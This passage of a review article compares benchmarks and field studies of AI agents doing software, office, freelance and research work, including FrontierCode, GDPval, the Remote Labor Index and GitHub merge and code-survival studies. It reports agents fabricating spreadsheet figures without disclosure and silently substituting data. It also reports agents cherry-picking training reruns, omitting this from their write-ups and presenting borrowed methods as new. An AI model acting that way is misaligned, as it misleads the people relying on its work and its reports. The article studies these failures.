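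The scope limits penalise agents that edit unrelated files or rewrite code nobody asked them to touch. Some limits are simple counts, while others need an LLM judge, for example to decide whether all the edits fall within one function. The limits may catch bugs as well as untidiness, since unrequested changes caused many of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues inspected.

Adapted tests are meant to prevent the false negatives that occur when a valid fix uses a different function name. A language model edits the tests, or sometimes the agent's program, so that both use the same names and error messages. These edits might also hide a real fault.

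To test each rubric, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Devin looks for further ways to cheat, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other benchmarks, but elsewhere they describe the 81% as the reduction in false positives alone, compared with SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

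### A warning that works but fails

One FrontierCode task uses jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The task is to route all of them through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which must add the prefix "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

When a warning runs over several lines, the maintainer wants the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through that function and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ standard error stream.

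For now, both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish them. But if the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write warnings to a file, the maintainer's version would send the whole message there, while Opus 4.8's version would send only the first line and leave the rest on the screen. The new function was meant to let the project control its warnings from one place, and the agent's change partly defeats that purpose.

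The rubric makes this criterion a blocker, so a change that fails it scores zero. A maintainer can reasonably refuse to merge such code, but the repair would take only a few minutes, and the change gets the same score as one that doesn't compile. Blockers turn a graded scale back into a threshold, which always loses information, though here experts at least chose the threshold deliberately.

### Score and pass rate

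FrontierCode has two measures that are easy to confuse. The pass rate is the share of runs that meet every blocker. The score also takes account of the other criteria, such as readability, which would not stop a merge by themselves. A run that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other run scores the weighted share of the rubric that it satisfies. It follows that

score = pass rate × average score of the passing runs

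If two of five runs of a task fail a blocker and the other three satisfy 90%, 80% and 70% of the rubric, the pass rate is 60%, but the score is (0 + 0 + 90 + 80 + 70)/5, or 48%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 13.4%, on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks of the original benchmark. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) concluded that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests. That doesn't follow, because the score also falls when acceptable work misses optional criteria. At least 13.4% of the runs passed, and at most 86.6% failed.

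The score and the pass rate can be close. Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of 150 tasks. The passing runs therefore satisfied about 93% of the rubric on average, and nearly all the lost points came from blockers. If Opus 4.8's passing runs on Diamond were equally good, its pass rate there would have been about 14%.

Hyrax's bigger mistake was treating the 50 hardest tasks as typical of the model's work. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Because each set contains the smaller ones, these averages imply scores of about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These estimates are approximate because Cognition uses each model's best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets.

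No maintainer reviewed these runs individually, either. The technology site *The Context* argues in *FrontierCode* (2026) that rubrics make subjective judgement more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective. In METR's golden baseline, maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's rubric will sometimes reject work that another would have accepted. Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer would agree with a rubric's result, so there is no baseline for adjusting FrontierCode's scores.

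### FrontierCode 2.0

In October 2026, Cognition replaced the benchmark with a harder version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for eight models on both the new version and the previous one, FrontierCode 1.1:

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
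| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The tasks got harder between versions; the models didn't get worse. The new tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance improvements. Their reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Some blockers test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also finds the same bug in similar code.

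Adding blockers lowers scores even if the agent's work is no worse. An agent that meets each blocker 93% of the time, independently of the others, passes 60% of tasks with seven blockers but only 48% of tasks with ten. Scores also can't easily be converted between versions, because the strongest models' scores fell by about 10 points and the weakest models' scores by about 25.

Comparing scores across versions can therefore be misleading. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% in June and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October, but the first score covers only the 50 hardest tasks of the original benchmark, so the two scores don't show a threefold improvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists that version separately from 2.0. It also notes that 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, and that models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. A difference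 of two or three points between models could come from the harness.

The results are mixed evidence on whether Cognition's commercial interest influenced the benchmark. In September, Cognition's launch announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), advertised the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score at 64% lower cost. A month later, Cognition published a version on which SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models above. A company designing the benchmark to flatter its own model would probably not have published that version. SWE-2 also does not seem to have been tuned narrowly to the old tasks, because its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build it, is about six points on both versions.

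FrontierCode's standard for "mergeable" may also be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found unusual cases that the original had missed. In one task, an automated audit found a security flaw in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some human-written changes that the projects accepted might therefore fail FrontierCode's blockers.

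FrontierCode covers far newer models than METR's study, but its published scores can't show whether the gap METR found has closed. The blockers include ordinary tests of whether the code works, and Cognition does not publish how many runs passed those tests but failed on scope or quality. Opus 5.5's 45.5% combines code that doesn't work with working code that a maintainer would send back.

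## Agents' finished work compared with professionals' work

Most kinds of work outside open-source software have no maintainers to accept or reject them, so researchers ask people to compare an agent's finished product, or deliverable, with a professional's for the same task. Two large comparisons appeared in October 2025. The best model in GDPval matched or beat the professional in almost half of the comparisons, but the best agent in the Remote Labor Index did so on one project in forty.

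### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These are the largest occupations by total pay whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own past work.

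Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the work a professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

The published results cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the occupation judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The judges saw the request and the files, and ranked the unlabelled deliverables from best to worst. Each comparison took an average of more than an hour.

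A model wins a comparison if the judge prefers its deliverable, and ties if the judge finds the two equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time, the best result of the seven models. This is slightly further from parity than it looks. Suppose two equally skilled people compete and judges call a share t of the comparisons ties. Each person wins half of the rest, so

win-or-tie rate at parity = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

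With no ties, parity is 50%. With 20% ties, it is 60%.

A win also doesn't show that the work was good enough to use, because the judge may have preferred the better of two poor reports. Work that loses a comparison may still be useful.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not edit the content, which sometimes identified Grok by name. Such clues could have influenced a judge with strong feelings about AI. OpenAI also has an interest in the results, although a competitor's model came first.

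Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to professionals' work most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and look at them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

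The requests contain everything a model needs to know, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context. On the other hand, the models tested are more than a year old. OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly, so current ones probably do better.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built from real freelance projects. They bought past work from freelancers, most of whom they found on the online marketplace Upwork. For each of the 240 projects, a freelancer supplied the client's brief, the input files, the finished deliverable, the price and the hours spent. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours.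 The average was 28.9 hours because some projects took more than 100.

In one brief, the client asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to fit a voiceover they provide. In another, the client asks for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic images of it in two colours of gold.

Evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if they judge that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

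Manus, an agent made by Butterfly Effect, had the highest automation rate in 2025, at 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client had ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next.

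With scores this close to zero, the automation rate could hardly distinguish one agent from another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare agents' deliverables in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Manus was rated 98 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so evaluators would be expected to prefer its work about 64% of the time. Their automation rates differed by less than two percentage points because the threshold hid most of the difference in quality.

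By mid-2026, the best agents had moved well off the floor. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release in 2025 (Manus) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, but better models don't explain all of the increase. The three newest models worked on a computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, because Fable 5's higher prices would otherwise have cut many projects short.

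The newer models' failures can be harder to spot. One architecture project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's deliverables as people did.

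### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tested several of the same models, so the difference between 47.6% and 2.5% has little to do with progress in AI. The tasks and the judging differed in several ways at once:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and product design |
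| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What evaluators knew | Neither deliverable was labelled | Which deliverable was the professional's |
| What evaluators decided | Which deliverable was better, or whether they were equal | Whether a client would accept the agent's work and it was at least as good as the professional's |
| Best result in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The Center for AI Safety sorted the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancer and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones, so the results don't support project size as the explanation for agents' failures. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at tasks a professional can do quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recorded piece of music. Success rates were low for projects of every length, so the results don't rule out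 some effect of size, but they do suggest that a version with only shorter projects would still be hard for agents.

The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Much freelance work produces video, sound or 3D models, and an agent that can't watch the animation it made or move through the building it modelled can't tell that something is wrong. The few projects on which agents succeeded in 2025 fit this explanation fairly well. They included reports, data visualisations written in code, logos and simple audio editing. But GDPval also contains some audio, video and design files, so the contrast isn't complete.

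GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both report how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's, but their standards of acceptance are harder to compare. GDPval judges don't know who produced each piece of work, and they can rate the professional's as the weaker one. In the Remote Labor Index, the reference is a freelancer's deliverable, which Mazeika and colleagues assume completes the project. Evaluators know which deliverable came from the agent and look for reasons a client might refuse it. This probably lowers the agents' scores, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because many deliverables were incomplete or wouldn't open.

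GDPval's figure is therefore the better guide for an employer who wants a first draft of a well-specified document, and the Remote Labor Index's is better for one who wants to commission an entire animation and pay on delivery.

### Office work in late 2026

Epoch AI tested newer models on tasks it does regularly and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The test covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The agents had to find the context they needed and use the right tools, which avoids one of GDPval's limitations.

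The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the rubric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch AI would accept from an employee.

A report that meets two-thirds of its criteria may still need a person to finish it, so a manager who saw only the 65% might expect to hand over too much of the work. Someone who heard only that every model failed would miss how much of the work the agents did. For comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and Epoch AI's staff, who set the tasks, know the work unusually well, so other employers might be easier or harder to satisfy.

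### How agents and people do the same job

A finished deliverable doesn't show how the agent made it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks, involving data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three freelancers for each task, for a total of 48 human recordings, and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different language models.

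The recordings consisted of screenshots, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Even after the researchers merged repeated actions, there were nearly a thousand per person. To make the recordings comparable, a program split each one wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same goal and gave each a label, such as "clean the data". In a second comparison, the researchers matched an agent's labelled steps with a person's.

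At this level, agents and people shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. But people used spreadsheets, slide editors and design programs, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, including logos and slides. An agent may therefore never see the slide it has made, which could explain many of the formatting faults that GDPval's judges disliked.

Agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers on tasks that both completed successfully. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

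The agents' work was also worse than the freelancers'. Programs checked the results at several points in each task, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. The cost figures include failed attempts, so if an agent costs $2.39 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $4.78. That is still cheap, but checking which attempts succeeded may cost more than running the agent.

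Agents sometimes invent or substitute data when they have trouble reading the files they were given. In one task, the agent had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another, a user supplied companies' annual reports as PDFs. The agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it used versions of the reports it found online instead. The substitution may have been harmless because the reports were public, but an agent that did the same with a company's private accounts could end up analysing the wrong data.

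Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may encourage this behaviour by rewarding an agent for producing an output without checking how the agent produced it. The program that checked the spreadsheet could detect wrong numbers because it had the right ones, which a client who needs the bills copied usually doesn't have.

Freelancers also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version worked only on laptops. A grader that only checks the work against the instructions gives no credit for this, although an employer might well expect it.

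About a quarter of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the results. The slowdown figure is unreliable because it comes from only about three recordings. About 12 of the 48 recordings involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps. The freelancers who handed over the whole task may also have been less skilled to begin with.

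Splitting a task between a person and an agent can help. Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't get to the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a single demonstration with a 2025 model, but it shows that an agent can fail a task even when it is able to do most of the work.

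### Research judged by the people who asked the question

Research is especially hard to grade because nobody has the right answer in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using questions whose answers other researchers had just found but not yet published. An agent worked on each question without access to the researchers' paper, and at least one of that paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

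Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was meant for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its own running costs, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access.

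The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

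The reviewers still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1.

The agents' opening ideas resembled the original authors', but the agents gave up on them too soon. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting unusual data. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

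Criticism didn't improve the papers much. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

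The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Nobody asked the same reviewers to judge a human team's attempt under the same conditions, so the study has no equivalent of METR's golden baseline. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

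Even so, noise or mild prejudice alone is unlikely to explain scores at the bottom of the scale, and the faults are specific enough for others to check. The sample is a more serious limit, because two questions can show that a capable agent sometimes fails at open-ended research, but not how often. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and found most of the same weaknesses, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

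### A measured result with a misleading write-up

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. They measured the gains and compared them with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

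On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

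The agents' own reports made the work look better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, and choosing the best of several runs can make a useless method look good by chance. If results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. Both reports also presented borrowed methods as new.

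By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that inflated its results for Epoch AI, recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The type of task may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a method that would beat a score, and rerunning the training could raise the method's score. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, which can report that something didn't work. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, an agent's honesty in one kind of task is weak evidence of its honesty in another.

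Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and didn't mention where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out both remain difficult. This qualifies the finding that agents can do all the engineering. The agents in the shadow evaluations could run any experiment they chose, but getting a known method to perform as well as it did for its inventors is a harder test of engineering than getting the code to run.

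## What happens to agents' work in real use

The maintainers in METR's study said whether they would merge a change, but nobody was going to use the code. GitHub has public records of hundreds of thousands of agents' changes, which show whether projects accepted them and what later happened to the code. The weakness of these records is that people chose which work to give to an agent and which results to submit.

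### Merge rates on GitHub

Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests made by coding agents in 116,211 projects (*AIDev*, 2026). *AIDev* identifies the agents by traces such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude. These traces don't prove who wrote the code. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab inspected 325 merged pull requests and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 89% of them, while people had written all the substantive code in 6%.

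Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev that went to projects with at least 100 stars. (A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user gives a project, and researchers use the count as a rough measure of popularity.) The projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The results varied greatly by agent. The table combines their figures with the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) for the three agents with the most pull requests:

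| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | Under 1 hour |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 9 hours |

Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, so it dominates the average. Without it, the merge rate falls to about 51%.

This doesn't mean Codex's code is twice as good as Copilot's. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) notes that Copilot can open a draft pull request by itself, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 changes and get 50 right. The first submits everything and has a merge rate of 50%. The second shows its work to a developer, who discards 40 of the bad attempts before they are submitted. The project merges 50 of the remaining 60, for a merge rate of 83%.

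*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accept documentation and maintenance changes more often than changes to what the software does. An agent that people use mainly for documentation will therefore look better than one they use for new features.

Whether projects accept agents' pull requests more often than people's depends on the agent and the sample. Popescu and colleagues collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, about 21,000 by people and the rest by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. In this sample, projects merged Codex's and Claude Code's changes more often than people's, and Copilot's and Devin's less often. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), summarising earlier work on AIDev, reports that agents had a lower acceptance rate than people in the same popular projects. Claude Code also had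 a lower acceptance rate when researchers compared its pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects. Comparisons within the same projects are fairer because each project applies its own standards to both agents and people.

### What a merge can hide

A merge rate is a success rate that counts a project's decisions to accept changes instead of passed tests. It is weak evidence of quality if the person deciding barely looked at the code, which is probably common in small projects. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, 75% of Codex's pull requests went to projects with no stars, compared with 41% of those written by people. Many of these projects probably have a single developer, who asks the agent for a change and then merges it.

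Merge times also suggest that Codex's changes often get little review. Half of its merged changes were merged within 30 seconds, which isn't long enough to read much code. The dataset records roughly one review for every human pull request but fewer than one for every ten from Codex. Some developers probably read the code in Codex's own interface first, which leaves no trace on GitHub. People also merge quickly when they work alone, and 43% of the human pull requests took under ten minutes to merge.

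Merge rates tend to be lower in projects that more people follow. Projects with at least 100 stars merged about 77% of agents' pull requests, not counting those still open. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked only at projects with at least 500 stars in the same dataset, where the figure was 61%. In those projects, 89% of the pull requests had at least one human comment. A different mix of agents may explain part of the drop.

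The acceptance rate also depends on which pull requests researchers count. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed ones that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences, which left 7,156 of the 33,596. Copilot's acceptance rate was 68.0% in this group and 43.0% in the whole set, while Devin's was 61.6% and 53.8%. The rates may be higher partly because the filter removes pull requests that nobody dealt with. Reviewers may also spend their time on changes that already look promising. Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge, and they offer the same explanation.

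A merged change may also have needed a lot of repair. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests closely, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, a reviewer had asked for specific changes and the agent had made them. The researchers chose some cases deliberately, so this share doesn't apply to GitHub as a whole. Popescu and colleagues cite a study of 567 pull requests by Claude Code in which nearly 55% were merged without revision. Merge rates count revised and unrevised changes alike, although only the unrevised ones saved the reviewer any work.

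Rejections are ambiguous as well. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that projects closed most rejected agent pull requests without commenting on any line of code, and that common reasons included duplicates and reviewers who never came back. A busy maintainer may close good work unread. One developer in the AIDev data submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 by hand over three years. Changes that arrive at that rate still need review, and increasingly another program does it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt these agents. Where that happens, a merge may show only that one model approved another's work.

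### How long the code lasts

If agents' merged code is poor, developers should soon have to rewrite it. Popescu and colleagues tested this on 1,560 commits (saved sets of edits) from each agent and the same number from people, all from merged pull requests. They checked whether the added lines were still present and unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Nearly half of the human commits were intact after three days, and every agent had a lower share of intact commits than people did at every interval. Agents' commits also had higher churn, which is the proportion of lines that later edits add or alter.

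The differences in survival were small. In random pairs of one human commit and one agent commit, the human commit survived better only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit did.

Rahman and colleagues got a different result when they followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025. The pull requests came from 215 projects that had merged changes from agents, people or both. By the end, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The researchers' model compared agents' code only with human code in the same project and allowed for the size of each pull request. It gave agents' lines a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given time developers were changing them at a rate 17% lower than human lines.

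These figures give each pull request equal weight. When Rahman and colleagues gave every line equal weight instead, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant. They illustrate the effect of weighting with an imaginary project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Developers changed 91% of the human code if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

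The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Rahman and colleagues also found no advantage for agents in the first two weeks (a hazard ratio of 1.01). The gap appeared later and was widest after 90 days, long after Popescu and colleagues had stopped tracking the code. Rahman and colleagues measured from the merge, whereas Popescu and colleagues measured from the agent's first substantive commit, so the latter's count of rework may include corrections that reviewers asked for before merging. Popescu and colleagues also sampled projects of similar popularity but did not compare agents with people inside the same project, so their result is weaker evidence of who writes more durable code. Rahman and colleagues mention differences in method as a possible explanation but did not test it.

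The study's result comes almost entirely from Copilot and Codex. Devin's code lasted about as long as human-written code over the whole period. The sample had only 31 pull requests from Claude Code and 44 from Cursor, too few to draw conclusions about either.

Even a clear result about how long code survives would be hard to interpret. A line can last because it works, because it sits in a file nobody opens, or because nobody has noticed the bug in it. Useful code often changes sooner because people build on it. Tests change less often than other code, and they made up 36% of the lines from the four agents other than Devin, compared with 24% of the human lines. Adjusting for the type and history of each file removed about a quarter of the agents' apparent survival advantage.

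The reasons for later edits are more informative than their timing. Rahman and colleagues used keywords in commit descriptions to classify later changes to agents' and people's code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's code, a difference that could be due to chance. They had not checked the keyword method against human judgement. They also cite a study in which 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by another that fixed a problem, compared with 2.34% of people's. Both rates are low, but the agents' rate was more than 50% higher. So there is some evidence that agents' merged code needs more fixing, but little that it is disposable.

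### Projects that adopted Cursor

Tracking individual changes can miss damage that builds up across a project. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for such damage in 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

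He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that did not. Looking only at the adopters before and after would not be enough, because growing projects collect more problems anyway. Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 156 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the others over the same months. The adopters would have reached about 120 without Cursor, so the estimated effect is 156/120, an increase of 30%.

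The study compared adopters with 1,380 projects that used the same programming languages and had developed similarly in earlier months. It fitted a statistical model to all the months without Cursor, predicted what each adopter would have done without it, and compared the prediction with what happened. This method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Nobody can verify that directly, but the groups did move together in the months before adoption.

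| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits per month | No significant change |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% |
| Code complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | No significant change |

The averages don't show how these effects changed over time. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. After two months, the gain in speed had disappeared, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

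A bigger program has more places for a problem, so more warnings don't by themselves mean worse code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth in a second analysis, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Most of the decline in quality therefore came from writing more code, and a smaller part came from code that was harder to follow than necessary.

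He and colleagues argue that the accumulated problems then slow a project down. Their model links higher complexity to less new code later, but they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's boost, and it rose by 42%. They also think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects kept some of the extra speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. That fits the idea that others had stopped using it, though people may also edit their settings most when they are busiest.

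The settings file shows only that someone in the project tried Cursor. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the file also wrote at least 80% of the commits, which makes a coincidence less likely. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers already used. An unmeasured event, such as a decision to rush out a new version, could also have led a project both to adopt Cursor and to accept messier code.

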